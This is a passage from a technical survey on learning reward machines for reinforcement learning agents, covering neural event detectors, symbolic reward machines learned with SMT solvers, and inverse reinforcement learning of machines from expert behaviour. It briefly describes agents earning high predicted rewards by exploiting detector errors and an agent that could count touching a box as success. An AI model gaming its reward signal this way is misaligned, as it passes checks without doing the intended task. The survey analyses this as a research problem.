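If the agent does not have the machine either, the same training procedure can adjust the matrices Mᵢ and R along with the detector. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, start all of them at arbitrary values and use a setting that pushes each row towards a single 1, so the result resembles an ordinary machine. Their agents generally did better than agents with a recurrent network in the same two kinds of environment, especially on tasks with forbidden items. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. The researchers supplied the correct number of symbols, which they describe as unrealistic, and left tests with a wrong number for future work.

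Without a given machine, the symbols also have no fixed meaning. Nothing connects "symbol 3" with coffee, and reordering the symbols in both the detector and the machine changes no prediction. With five symbols, every solution therefore has 5! = 120 equivalent versions. Dewidar and Umili present the learned machine as easier to explain than a recurrent network, but a person would first have to work out what each symbol means by looking at the images that trigger it.

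### Learning detectors from labelled trajectories

Labelled examples avoid the problem of swapped symbols, because a person or program states which event is which. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network once to detect events, using a fixed set of trajectories in which every step has its correct label. Somebody then writes a reward machine for each new task. The agent runs this machine on the network's labels to compute its own rewards, and learns the task from them without receiving any true rewards or outcomes.

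They tested the method in two simulated environments:

- GeoGrid is an 8 by 8 grid with coloured triangles and circles. The data were 5,000 trajectories of 100 random steps each, so 500,000 labelled steps, with five events for colour and shape.
- DrawerWorld has a robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes. The researchers steered the robot by hand to collect 350 trajectories, none of which involved deliberately handling more than one box. The events record which drawers are open, which boxes the robot is holding and which boxes are in which drawer.

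A handwritten labelling function labelled both sets. Li and colleagues note that human annotators could do this instead, but they did not test how many labels people would have to provide or how many errors the method could tolerate. The DrawerWorld detector also received object positions as numbers, which is easier than recognising the objects in camera images.

#### Building hints for new tasks

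A robot that moves at random will almost never open a drawer and lift a box, so rewards from the machine alone would come too rarely. The method therefore also learns, from the same data, how close each situation is to making each event true or false. For an event x, the value V(x, s) is about γᵏ if the agent can make x true in k steps from situation s. The five events in GeoGrid need ten such functions, one for making each event true and one for making it false.

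The program combines them to estimate progress on any task. For "red and triangle" it takes the smaller of the two values, and for "red or triangle" the larger. It then estimates the value of being in situation s and machine state u as

V(s, u) ≈ max [V(φ, s) · (r + γv(u′))],

where the maximum covers all transitions out of u. Each transition has a condition φ, a reward r and a next state u′, and v(u′) is a rough value for that state which ignores the agent's position. The agent receives an extra reward whenever the estimate rises and a penalty when it falls.

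These estimates can be far off. Suppose γ is 0.9, a red circle is two steps away, a blue triangle is three steps away, and the only red triangle is ten steps away. The program combines 0.81 and 0.73 into 0.73, but the true value is 0.35. Li and colleagues show that their estimates for "and" are never too low and those for "or" are never too high. Standard shaping would leave the best policy unchanged despite such errors. The researchers used a variant without the discount factor, which worked better in their tests but weakens that protection.

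#### Results on new tasks

The agent learned all four GeoGrid tasks almost perfectly. In DrawerWorld, it learned to pick up the three boxes in a given order, although no trajectory in the data showed this. It held up the red box for about 1,540 steps on average, compared with 736 in the best recorded trajectory. Finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer was harder, with an average return of 0.61 out of 1. Without the extra rewards, the agent scored 0 on all three DrawerWorld tasks.

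The researchers also trained a network to predict each task's rewards directly from the same data, without detectors or a machine. In DrawerWorld, agents that followed this network earned high predicted rewards but almost no true ones. The previous section discussed this danger, that a policy learns to trigger a detector's errors. Self-assigned rewards from the detectors and machine were more reliable, and in every task true performance improved as these rewards rose.

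Still, the method has no success signal that could reveal a mistake. If the detector registered the red box as lifted whenever the gripper touched it, the agent could learn to touch the box and count that as success. Prob-IRM and the method of Verginis and colleagues would at least receive outcomes or rewards that contradicted their predictions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between how the agent interprets an event and what people mean by it could lead to harmful behaviour.

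### What people still have to supply

All of these designs remove the handwritten labelling function from the agent, but each needs other information in its place.

| Work | What the detector or label estimate learns from | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Verginis and colleagues | repeated sensor readings | vocabulary, sensors with known error rates, correct rewards |
| Umili and colleagues | rewards for each stage of progress | the machine and the source of those rewards |
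| Pannacci and colleagues | outcomes of many tasks | a formula for each task and correct outcomes |
| Dewidar and Umili | rewards | the number of symbols and the source of the rewards |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | a label for every step of the recorded trajectories | vocabulary, recorded trajectories and a machine for each new task |

In the experiments, programs with access to the true labels produced the sensor readings, rewards, outcomes and training labels. The results therefore show that agents can learn detectors from each kind of information, but they do not show whether providing that information for a real building would take less work than writing the labelling function by hand.

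## Replacing the labelling function with conditions on the raw state

The neural detectors in the previous section still produce labels for the machine to read. In March 2026, Krug and Neider proposed the symbolic reward machine, which needs no labels because it reads the environment's state directly. A transition can therefore carry a condition such as 3 ≤ x < 4 in place of an event name.

### The case against handwritten labelling functions

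One technical reason to replace the labelling function is that standard environments don't output labels. They take an action and return a state and a reward, as in Gymnasium, a popular collection of test environments. Somebody has to modify these environments to add labels before a reward machine can use them.

That person then has to choose between a general labelling function and a specific one, as described in the first section. Krug and Neider consider it impractical either to extend the labelling function for every new task or to design it in advance for all possible tasks. A simple reward machine still can't output a reward at a place the designer forgot to label.

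More expressive reward machines do not necessarily help. *FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco et al., 2025) proposed reward machines whose transitions can depend on conditions about whole sets of objects, which often reduces the number of states. But to express that x lies in a certain range, the designer must still supply an event for that exact range, and a continuous x has infinitely many ranges.

Zhou and Li (2022) had already used the name "symbolic reward machine" in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, for machines whose conditions can refer to the entire trajectory so far. In their approach, the user specifies the machine's states and transitions and leaves some values blank for an algorithm to fill in. Krug and Neider's conditions refer only to the current raw state, so only the machine's states can record earlier events. Their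 algorithm also learns the machine's states and transitions.

### The office task in both forms

A symbolic reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state q₀ and transitions of the form (p, φ, q), where the formula φ is the transition's guard. If the machine is in p and the environment's new state satisfies φ, the machine moves to q and outputs the reward σ(p, φ). Guards in this work use linear real arithmetic, so they compare weighted sums of state variables with constants and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Guards that lead from one machine state to different states must never hold at the same time, and every possible input must satisfy some guard.

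Krug and Neider use a larger office of 15 by 11 squares. The agent must visit the left inner office (E), then the right inner office (F), and then return to its starting position (A), for rewards of 1, 2 and 10.

| Machine state | Label machine moves on when | Symbolic machine moves on when | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E occurs | 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | F occurs | x and y lie in F's ranges | 2 | 2 |
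| 2 | A occurs | x and y lie in A's ranges | 10 | 3 |

On any other input, both machines stay in their current states and output 0. E's guard covers only the square (5,5) in the discrete office, but it covers the whole room in the continuous office, where the agent can stand at points such as (5.37, 5.81).

Conditions on the state also solve the problem of the broken coffee machine from the first section, because a symbolic machine can distinguish the broken coffee machine from the working one by their coordinates.

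Symbolic machines still cannot express some rewards. A guard tests the new state but not the action, so the machine cannot penalise the agent for the fuel an action uses unless the state records it. Each transition also outputs one fixed number, so a finite machine can output only finitely many values. In a continuous building, it cannot express a reward that shrinks steadily with distance from the goal, because that reward takes infinitely many values.

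### How LSRM finds the guards

The learning algorithm, LSRM, runs the same counterexample loop as JIRP but stores raw states instead of labels. It uses an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver so that it can also find values for unknown real numbers. As in JIRP, the solver looks for a minimal machine.

In the first of LSRM's two settings, the user supplies a list of candidate formulas. The solver decides which formula connects which states and what reward each transition outputs. Since the formulas are fixed, the program can work out in advance which of them overlap.

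In the second setting, the user supplies only a template with blanks. Krug and Neider use a box, which limits every state variable v to a range b ≤ v < b′. The solver fills in the two constants for each variable and can also negate the box, so that the guard holds everywhere outside it. The office has two state variables, so a guard there has four unknown constants.

The program can no longer check for overlaps in advance, and making the solver check every possible state would slow it down severely. LSRM instead defines each guard to hold only when its own template holds and no other template of the same machine state does, so two guards can never hold together. If some positions satisfy no guard, the program adds a transition that stays in the same state and outputs 0.

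Suppose the agent first reaches E by walking through (3,5) and (4,5) to (5,5), with rewards 0, 0 and 1. A one-state machine that gives 1 wherever x ≥ 4.5 fits this walk, because the data don't yet limit the other three sides of the box. When the agent later steps on (6,5) and receives 0, the box has to end before x = 6. Visits to (5,4) and (5,6) fix the remaining sides. A second visit to (5,5) then earns nothing, so the machine needs another state.

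The data must therefore also cover the states near each event's borders, since the borders are learned from the data. On the grid, any border between 4 and 5 has the same effect, but in a continuous room, each visit near the wall narrows the gap between the learned border and the true one, and no finite number of visits closes it.

### Results in the two offices

Krug and Neider used two office tasks, the second of which was a run to the upper right, upper left and lower right corners. They also changed Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In their version, the car had to reach a right peak, return to the valley and nearly stop, and then reach a left peak. At regular intervals, they tested the current policy by running it 20 times without exploration. They averaged the reward over the last ten of these tests and reported it as a share of the highest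 possible reward.

| Agent | What it receives besides states and rewards | Discrete office | Continuous environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, or a neural version that sees the last 100 states | nothing | poor | poor |
| label machine | the true machine and labels | optimal | good, not optimal |
| symbolic machine | the true machine | optimal | good, not optimal |
| LSRM, first setting | candidate formulas | optimal | good, not optimal |
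| LSRM, second setting | the box template | optimal | good, not optimal |

Agents given the true machine also fell short in the continuous environments, so errors in the learned machines cannot fully explain the shortfall. All of these agents used neural networks to estimate values, and Q-learning with neural networks is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

Krug and Neider describe four learned machines for the task with E, F and A, one for each combination of setting and office. None looked exactly like the true machine, but three gave the same rewards as it did on every trajectory that can occur. The exception was the machine that LSRM learned from templates in the continuous office. Its box for E ran from about 4.99995 to 6.0005 in x and from 5.002 to just over 6 in y, while the true box runs from 5 to 6 in both. The two boxes differ over about 0.25% of the room's area. They report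 similar results for the other tasks.

Small errors like this can still be a nuisance, because LSRM restarts its policy after every counterexample. JIRP must eventually run out of new machines to try, but LSRM has infinitely many boxes to choose from, so in a continuous room its revisions may never stop. The theorem for templates guarantees a correct machine in the limit if the templates can express the true guards and the agent observes every possible sequence of states infinitely often. If movement has any continuous randomness, the agent is unlikely to observe the exact same sequence even twice. The guarantee of an optimal policy covers only finite environments.

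### Where the designer's knowledge goes

A user who supplies candidate formulas has effectively written a labelling function. If each formula has a name and the environment reports which names apply, the symbolic machine becomes an ordinary reward machine. Krug and Neider use this point to explain why the two kinds of machine performed identically when they started from the same random seed. They also accept that users often lack the expertise to supply the formulas.

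The template setting saves more work because the designer does not have to tell the program where E is. The designer still has to choose the template's shape, how many templates each machine state may use, and the variables that describe the environment. These choices are easy in the office because every room is a square aligned with the axes. However, a single box cannot represent a diagonal corridor. It also cannot represent the condition that a red block is on top of a blue one if both can move, because that depends on the difference between their heights and a box limits each height separately. A template for differences would work, but the designer would have to know that the task needs one.

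Coordinates also make the machine harder to reuse. If the furniture moves, "coffee, then office" remains correct as long as the labelling function reflects the new layout, but a guard such as 5 ≤ x < 6 does not remain correct, so LSRM would have to learn a new machine. ISA learned one machine from many random layouts, but for the same reason LSRM could do so only if the state included the objects' positions.

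Sensor noise is another difficulty. If a position sensor is off by a few centimetres, the same reading near a doorway can come with a reward of 1 on one visit and 0 on the next. LSRM has to reproduce every stored reward exactly, so it would probably add machine states to account for sensor errors, much as ISA does for wrong labels.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* avoids templates by letting a solver label each environment state separately. The method makes no assumption about the shape of an event, but it requires a finite list of states. In the grid worlds where the researchers demonstrated it, the label of one square does not help the solver label the square beside it.

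#### Camera images

A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 variables, so a single box guard would have 14,112 constants. The main obstacle, however, is that "coffee is visible" does not correspond to a range of brightness for each pixel, so the theorem's condition on the templates fails. The solver can always draw a tight box around one image that earned a reward, but a picture of the same coffee machine from a step further away or in dimmer light will fall outside it. If the solver widens the box to include both pictures, the box may also admit images with no coffee in them.

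To use LSRM with a camera, a designer would first need to write or train a program that turns images into meaningful variables, such as the robot's position. That program would do much of what a labelling function does. Umili and colleagues point out that most methods based on logic or automata need either a finite, discrete environment or a known mapping from raw states to symbols. Their detectors learn that mapping from rewards, and Pannacci and colleagues did the same with changing layouts, but both methods start from a known machine or formula. LSRM therefore suits robots and simulators that already report a few well-chosen quantities, where it removes the labelling function.

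### Can people read a learned machine?

Krug and Neider argue that a learned machine gives its user a step-by-step explanation of the task, and that formulas are easier to interpret than labels, but they did not test this on human readers. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) had already argued that people can easily understand learned automata because they can see them as diagrams and follow each step of the computation. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a learned automaton helps practitioners reason about what the agent is learning.

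"5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" is more precise than "E" for someone with a floor plan, but "left inner office" is clearer for anyone else. The formulas that LSRM learns are also messier than those in the table above. In the discrete office, for example, the program added transitions for positions between the squares, where the agent can never be.

A machine can also predict every reward correctly and still misrepresent the task. In the continuous office, LSRM with candidate formulas learned a machine with three states instead of four. After the agent returns to A and earns 10, this machine goes back to the state that follows E. The attempt ends as soon as the agent earns the 10, so nothing happens after this transition and no counterexample can correct it. A reader of the machine would still conclude that the agent should keep walking between F and A, for 12 points per round.

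Tests with people have used other kinds of specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people temporal logic rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time, and tended to approve rules that allowed the robot to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people.

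An easier task gave a much better result. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 15 people as non-experts and showed them small tables of rewards for simulated robots and a self-driving car. Participants chose which of three videos showed the behaviour each table would produce, and were right 91% of the time. The researchers left a comparison with reward machines to future work.

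The two results probably differ mostly because the questions differed. Recognising the behaviour that a specification encourages takes one good match, whereas approving the specification means ruling out every bad behaviour it permits. An engineer checking a learned machine before using it has to do the second, which is harder. A diagram with three transitions should be easier to check than a temporal-logic formula with dozens of symbols, but that is an untested guess.

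*ReShap* (2026) reports a user study that researchers could adapt to reward machines. Fifty participants saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree that chooses the player's moves, and had to work out which move the tree would make. The study recorded their accuracy, response times and how much they trusted the tree. An adapted study could show people the three-state machine from the continuous office and ask what the agent should do once it has returned to A.

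## Inferring the task from an expert's behaviour

LSRM needs no labels, but like JIRP it needs the correct reward after every step. If nobody can supply rewards, a learner can watch an expert do the task and work out which rewards would explain the expert's behaviour. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning.

An expert's behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Under the usual definition of a best policy, a reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. More sensible rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an expert repeatedly delivers coffee and earns 1 per delivery, with γ = 0.99. A second expert earns 0.99 for picking up a cup, loses 0.01 on each step of carrying it and earns 0 for the delivery. If a cup arrives k steps after the pickup, both experts earn a discounted total of 0.99ᵏ for it, so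 they behave identically. The second reward is the first with the kind of shaping that ISA uses, so both also lead to the same behaviour in any other building. Other ambiguities are more dangerous because they affect behaviour only when the building changes.

### Histories that the expert treats differently

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) assume that the learner has the labelling function but sees no rewards. The expert knows the reward machine and acts on the combined state ⟨s, u⟩, of which the learner sees only s. The learner also knows how likely the expert is to take each action in every state after every possible label history.

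If the expert acts differently in the same state s after two histories, the histories must lead to different machine states u, because only u can explain the difference. One example is an expert who repeats the Coffee task endlessly and passes through the square (4,5), just above the office. In this work every square has exactly one label, so empty squares are labelled "none". The histories below omit consecutive repeats.

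| Label history | Expert's usual move from (4,5) |
|---|---|
| none | up, to fetch coffee |
| none, coffee, none | down, to the office |
| none, coffee, none, office, none | up, to fetch more coffee |

The second history must lead to a different machine state from the first and third. The first and third may or may not share a state, since two different machine states can produce the same behaviour on one square.

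As in JIRP, a SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies the constraints. For each label k it fills in a matrix B_k of zeros and ones, in which the entry in row i and column j is 1 if k takes the machine from state i to state j. Each row contains exactly one 1. If e₁ is a column with a 1 for the starting state, then after the history k₁, …, kₗ the column

B_kₗᵀ … B_k₁ᵀ e₁

has its 1 at the machine's current state. For every pair of histories that the expert treats differently, these two columns must have their 1 in different places. An optional constraint helps when it doesn't matter how long each stage takes: if a label leads into a state, repeating the label leaves the machine there.

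The coffee example needs more than one state. With two states and the optional constraint, two pairs of histories are enough to find the correct machine. The first pair determines four of the six transitions. If "none" took the machine from state 1 to state 2, it would also have to keep it in state 2, and both histories would end there. So "none" leaves the machine in state 1, coffee takes it to state 2, and it stays in state 2 on both "none" and coffee. The second pair forces office to take the machine from state 2 back to state 1, where a repeated office label then has no effect.

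Shehab and colleagues point out that this step requires only that the expert's behaviour depends on the past through some machine over the labels. The expert doesn't have to be good at the task, and the learner doesn't have to know how the environment responds to actions.

### From the machine to its rewards

Finding the numerical rewards takes stronger assumptions. The expert must maximise

E [ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λH(π(·|sₜ, uₜ))) ],

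where H is the entropy of the expert's choice of action, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The constant λ sets how much the expert values randomness compared with reward. The best policy under this objective is unique, and it takes action a with probability

π(a|s, u) = exp((Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u)) / λ),

where Q is the value of taking a and V is the value of being in ⟨s, u⟩. With λ = 1, an action that is worth 2 more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. A reward of 0 everywhere now predicts completely random behaviour, so it no longer explains an expert who heads for the coffee.

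With λ = 1, taking logarithms gives one equation for each state, machine state and action:

log π(a|s, u) = Σ p(s′|s, a) · [δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′)] − V(s, u),

where the sum covers the possible next states s′. The left side is known from the expert's behaviour, and the unknown rewards and values appear only in sums, so solving for them is a problem in linear algebra. A 16-square environment with four actions, four labels and four machine states gives up to 256 equations for at most 80 unknowns.

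Even so, the equations can have many solutions. Adding the same constant to every reward raises all values equally, so the policy doesn't change. Shaping like the second coffee expert's doesn't change the policy either.

### What behaviour leaves open

Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their best policies have the same action probabilities in every state after every possible label history. Behaviour alone can identify a machine only up to this equivalence. Machines that output the same rewards on every trace are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can output different rewards.

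One of their experiments shows how an expert's behaviour can hide differences in reward. A robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. It must build one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a third. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it builds the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. Its actions no longer affect its rewards after either outcome, so the expert acts at random after both success and failure.

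The true machine has four states, but the solver found one with three, which merges success and failure into a single state. Such a machine can still produce the right behaviour by giving different rewards for entering that state through success and through failure. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of about 100 on success is worth as much as a reward of 1 per step for ever. But the machine's state would not show whether the robot had succeeded. When the researchers allowed four states, more than 1,000 solutions fitted the same data.

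The building where the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine is a problem here too. If the task is a single delivery, an expert without coffee walks towards the coffee machine, and so does an expert who has coffee but has wandered back, because the office is in the same direction. The expert's behaviour on a given square therefore never depends on its history. As a result, the solver makes the same mistake as ISA and returns a one-state machine that rewards reaching the office, which is policy-equivalent to the correct machine in that building.

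### How long the histories must be

The learner can't compare infinitely many histories, so it needs a length at which it can stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| · u_max²

are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For 16 environment states and 3 machine states this is 144. Longer histories cannot rule out any machine that has passed all the tests up to that length.

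The proof works by removing cycles. Suppose a candidate machine passes every test up to the limit but fails on a longer pair of histories. The expert treats the two histories differently, but the candidate ends in the same state after both. As in the tighter bound on JIRP's episodes, the number of combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate state is limited, here to at most |S| · u_max², so a history longer than the limit must visit some combination twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter history that is still possible in the environment and ends in the same combination. Repeating this brings both histories within the limit. The expert still treats them differently, because the true machine's final states have not changed, and the candidate still ends in the same state after both. The candidate would therefore have failed a test within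 the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

In practice, much shorter histories were enough. The researchers stopped when all remaining solutions were the same machine with its states numbered differently.

| Task | Environment states | Length of histories | Pairs treated differently | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 seconds |
| the same with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 seconds |
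| build three block arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 seconds |
| build two arrangements, avoid a third | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.5 seconds |

The theorem would have required histories of length 256 for the first task. The robot has to pass through the hallway between rooms, so a history needs five labels instead of three to get past the third room. Without the constraint on repeated labels, the first task had 168,341 pairs and took the solver 7 seconds. The solver recovered the true machine in the first three tasks and the smaller equivalent one in the last.

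### From exact probabilities to demonstrations

These experiments gave the learner the expert's exact action probabilities. A person who demonstrates a task provides only a sample of actions, and two samples will almost always differ slightly. The learner therefore accepts a pair only if the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the expert has been in state s after a given history n times, the total error in the estimated probabilities exceeds ε with a chance of at most

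(2^|A| − 2) · exp(−nε²/2),

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner sets ε to half the difference between the two estimates and accepts the pair if the two chances add up to less than a chosen limit α.

Suppose an expert with four possible actions moves down 80% of the time and up 20% of the time after one history, and does the reverse after the other. With α = 0.05, the learner needs 36 visits after each history. If the split is 55% to 45%, it needs about 1,270. Each visit must be to the same square after the same history of labels, so the amount of data needed grows quickly with the length of the task.

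For the task with three block arrangements, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 solutions, 5,000 left four, and a million left only the true machine and its renumbered copy. In the task with a forbidden arrangement, 1,000 demonstrations narrowed the choice to two machines, and a million were not enough to choose between them. One of the two ignores the forbidden arrangement. The expert acts at random after building that arrangement, so telling the two machines apart could take far more data.

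Some accepted pairs will still be wrong, and a single wrong pair can leave the solver with no solution. The researchers therefore used a version of SAT solving that satisfies as many pairs as it can. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They used a million demonstrations and divided the arm's positions and speeds into 17.4 million states. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the accepted pairs were wrong. The ordinary solver found no machine, while the version that allows for errors found two, the same two that remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs.

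The last test used real animals, for which no true machine is known. Thirsty mice explored a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. From 200 trajectories of 22 steps each, the method learned a two-state machine that fits earlier descriptions of the mice, which first look for water and then explore or return home. The rewards fit much less well. The policy they imply differed from the observed one by 2.66 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.97 for a policy that acts at random. About 92% of the observed action probabilities were zero, because the mice never tried most actions in most places. The researchers had to raise these zeros to 0.05 before they could take logarithms.

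### Learning the labels too

The 2025 method still depends on a correct labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, removes that requirement. The learner now compares histories of raw states, such as sequences of squares, and the solver must also determine which squares share a label.

This adds one true-or-false variable for each combination of label and environment state. The variable L_pk is true if state k has label p, and each state must have exactly one label. The machine's reaction to reaching state k is then

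M_k = (B₁ ∧ L₁ₖ) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L₂ₖ) ∨ …,

which picks out the matrix of whichever label k has. The rest of the formula works as before, with M_k in place of B_k. For the patrol task with four rooms, the number of variables doubles from 64 to 128. The user has to set a limit on the number of labels, but can always set it to the number of environment states.

Histories of length |S| · u_max² are again enough. The proof is almost the same, because a candidate's labels depend only on the environment state, so removing a cycle from a history still doesn't change the state in which either machine ends.

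Both test environments were 4 by 4 grids in which the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring square. In one task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. The other was the patrol task. With histories of length 9, the method recovered the correct machine and grouped the squares correctly in both tasks. It also did so when the rooms had irregular shapes. The learned labels have no names, as with symbols learned from rewards.

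### Asking about chosen histories

The number of histories almost quadruples with each extra step, so the learner could never list all those of length 144. At length 9, the patrol task had 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs that the expert treated differently, which took 24.8 gigabytes to store.

Most of these pairs add nothing new. The active version of the method starts from short histories, for which it collects the machines that still fit, and then repeats these steps:

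1. It takes a sample of 50 to 200 of the remaining machines.
2. It searches for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end on the same square and about which the sampled machines disagree. Ideally, half of the machines end in the same state after both histories and half do not.
3. It asks how the expert would act after each history in the 250 best pairs.
4. It adds the pairs that the expert treats differently to the formula and solves it again.

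If the expert acts differently after the two histories in an ideal pair, that rules out half of the candidates. If the expert acts the same way after both, that rules out none, because different machine states can lead to the same behaviour.

In the pickup task, histories of length 3 left more than 150,000 candidates, of which the researchers kept 10,000. With samples of 100 machines, all 15 runs reached the correct answer by length 12, while choosing pairs at random had not helped by length 20. In the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates. With samples of 200 machines, 29 of 30 runs reached the correct answer by length 13, while random choice left 378 candidates on average.

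| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs stored | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total running time | 2 hours | 59 minutes |

With histories of length 6, the active version spent 2,350 of its 3,545 seconds on the starting problem. The solver took 0.8 seconds for the same task and length when the labels were known. Most of the running time therefore comes from not knowing the labels, and choosing better questions afterwards cannot reduce that part.

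The questions could also take a lot of work to answer in practice. In the experiments, the program looked up the expert's exact action probabilities. A human expert can't state such probabilities and would have to demonstrate repeatedly what to do after each chosen history. Going from length 6 to length 13 takes up to 1,750 pairs, or 3,500 histories. With 36 demonstrations for each history, that is up to 126,000 demonstrations for a grid of 16 squares, and 36 is enough to detect only large differences in behaviour. The researchers describe the method as a foundation, not a complete practical solution.

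### Habits, locked doors and other misreadings

When an expert replaces rewards, the expert's behaviour is the only evidence of the task. Suppose an office worker always walks past the mail room after delivering coffee, out of habit. The learner would add a machine state to record the delivery, and the equations would assign a reward to visiting the mail room. Nothing in the data marks this as a habit. The theorem guarantees a machine that reproduces the worker's behaviour, whether or not the employer wanted it.

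The exact form of the expert's randomness also matters. The equations infer each action's value from its probability, so a frequent mistake looks like something the expert values. But real mistakes need not follow this formula. A person may take a wrong turn because a corner is confusing, even if that turn is much worse than the right one. This mismatch may partly explain the poor fit for the mice, though the data were also sparse.

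Recovering the rewards also requires correct transition probabilities. If an expert takes a detour because a door is locked, but the learner's model has the door open, the learner has to explain the detour by a reward for something along the way. An agent trained on that reward would keep taking the detour after somebody unlocked the door.

### Ranking machines by probability

A SAT solver rules machines out but doesn't rank the remaining ones by plausibility. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, instead score every candidate machine, together with its reward values, by how probable it makes the demonstrations. They assume that the labels, the number of machine states and the list of possible reward values are known. They model the expert as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's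 long-term value if the expert acts perfectly afterwards. With their setting of α = 50, an action whose Q is 0.05 lower than another's is about 12 times less likely to be chosen.

The method uses Bayes' rule to combine this score with a preference for simple machines. Before seeing any data, it gives each transition a 75% chance of a reward of 0 and a 60% chance of staying in the same state. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, each additional rewarded transition divides a machine's initial probability by three.

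The search begins with a random machine and changes a few transitions at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score. It also keeps some that don't, but less often as the search goes on. Each new machine requires computing the best policy for the whole environment, so this method also needs the environment's transition probabilities. It isn't guaranteed to find the best machine in a limited time.

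| Task | Demonstrations | Machines tried per run | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a charger, avoid lava, dry off first if wet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| deliver coffee without breaking decorations | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| the same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent did better than the expert in both coffee tasks because the expert was deliberately noisy and the agent was not. So a learner that allows for mistakes doesn't have to copy them. In the second task, the learned machine was exactly right.

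The other two machines contained errors that don't show up in the table's rewards. The charging machine also rewards charging while wet. The expert rarely did this, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about it, and the agent never did it because its best route had no water on it. In a layout where the shortest route to the charger leads through water, the machine would reward the agent for charging wet. In the task with two kinds of coffee, the machine treats breaking a decoration while carrying strong coffee as if the agent had swapped it for weak coffee, when breaking one actually ends the attempt in failure. The agent avoided decorations anyway.

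### Machines from robot demonstrations

A robot that learns from video has neither a small list of states nor known transition probabilities. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) built reward machines from demonstrations of robot tasks, but they relied on a given mapping from the robot's situation to events. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) derive both the events and the reward machine from video.

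Their method relies on demonstrations spending more time at subgoals than in between. A neural network pretrained on ordinary photographs turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. The most typical frame of each group becomes the picture of a subgoal, such as "red block in place". The event for that subgoal occurs whenever the current frame is close enough to the picture. Each subgoal also becomes a machine state, and the machine has a transition wherever one subgoal followed another in a demonstration. The agent earns a reward for reaching the last subgoal, plus a shaping reward based on how many transitions remain.

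Baert and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks in which a robot arm stacks or places two or three blocks. One demonstration was enough for stacking, because the blocks have only one possible order. Placing three blocks took six demonstrations, one for each order. The method found the correct machine in all five tasks. Agents trained with these machines learned about as well as agents given a handwritten machine and the exact positions of the blocks, except in stacking three blocks, where agents with the handwritten machine earned higher rewards. Sometimes the learned detector failed to recognise a correctly placed block, and the agent then stayed in the same machine state until the attempt ended.

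Six demonstrations are far fewer than a million, but the tasks were also much easier to infer. The final frame shows the finished task, so the expert's goal does not have to be inferred. A program controlled the robot, so the demonstrations contained no hesitation or mistakes. A person who paused to think with a block in mid-air could create a subgoal that isn't part of the task. The researchers also tuned three settings for each task, including the number of similar frames that make a subgoal, which ranged from 15 to 110. They could check the result against the correct machine, which somebody with a new task would not have.

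The machines' state is also limited to the last subgoal recognised from the camera images, so they can't distinguish the first visit to a subgoal from the second. This was enough for stacking blocks, where the image shows how far the robot has got, but it would not be enough for a robot that has to press the same button twice if the scene looks the same after each press.

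## Having a foundation model write the machine and the detectors

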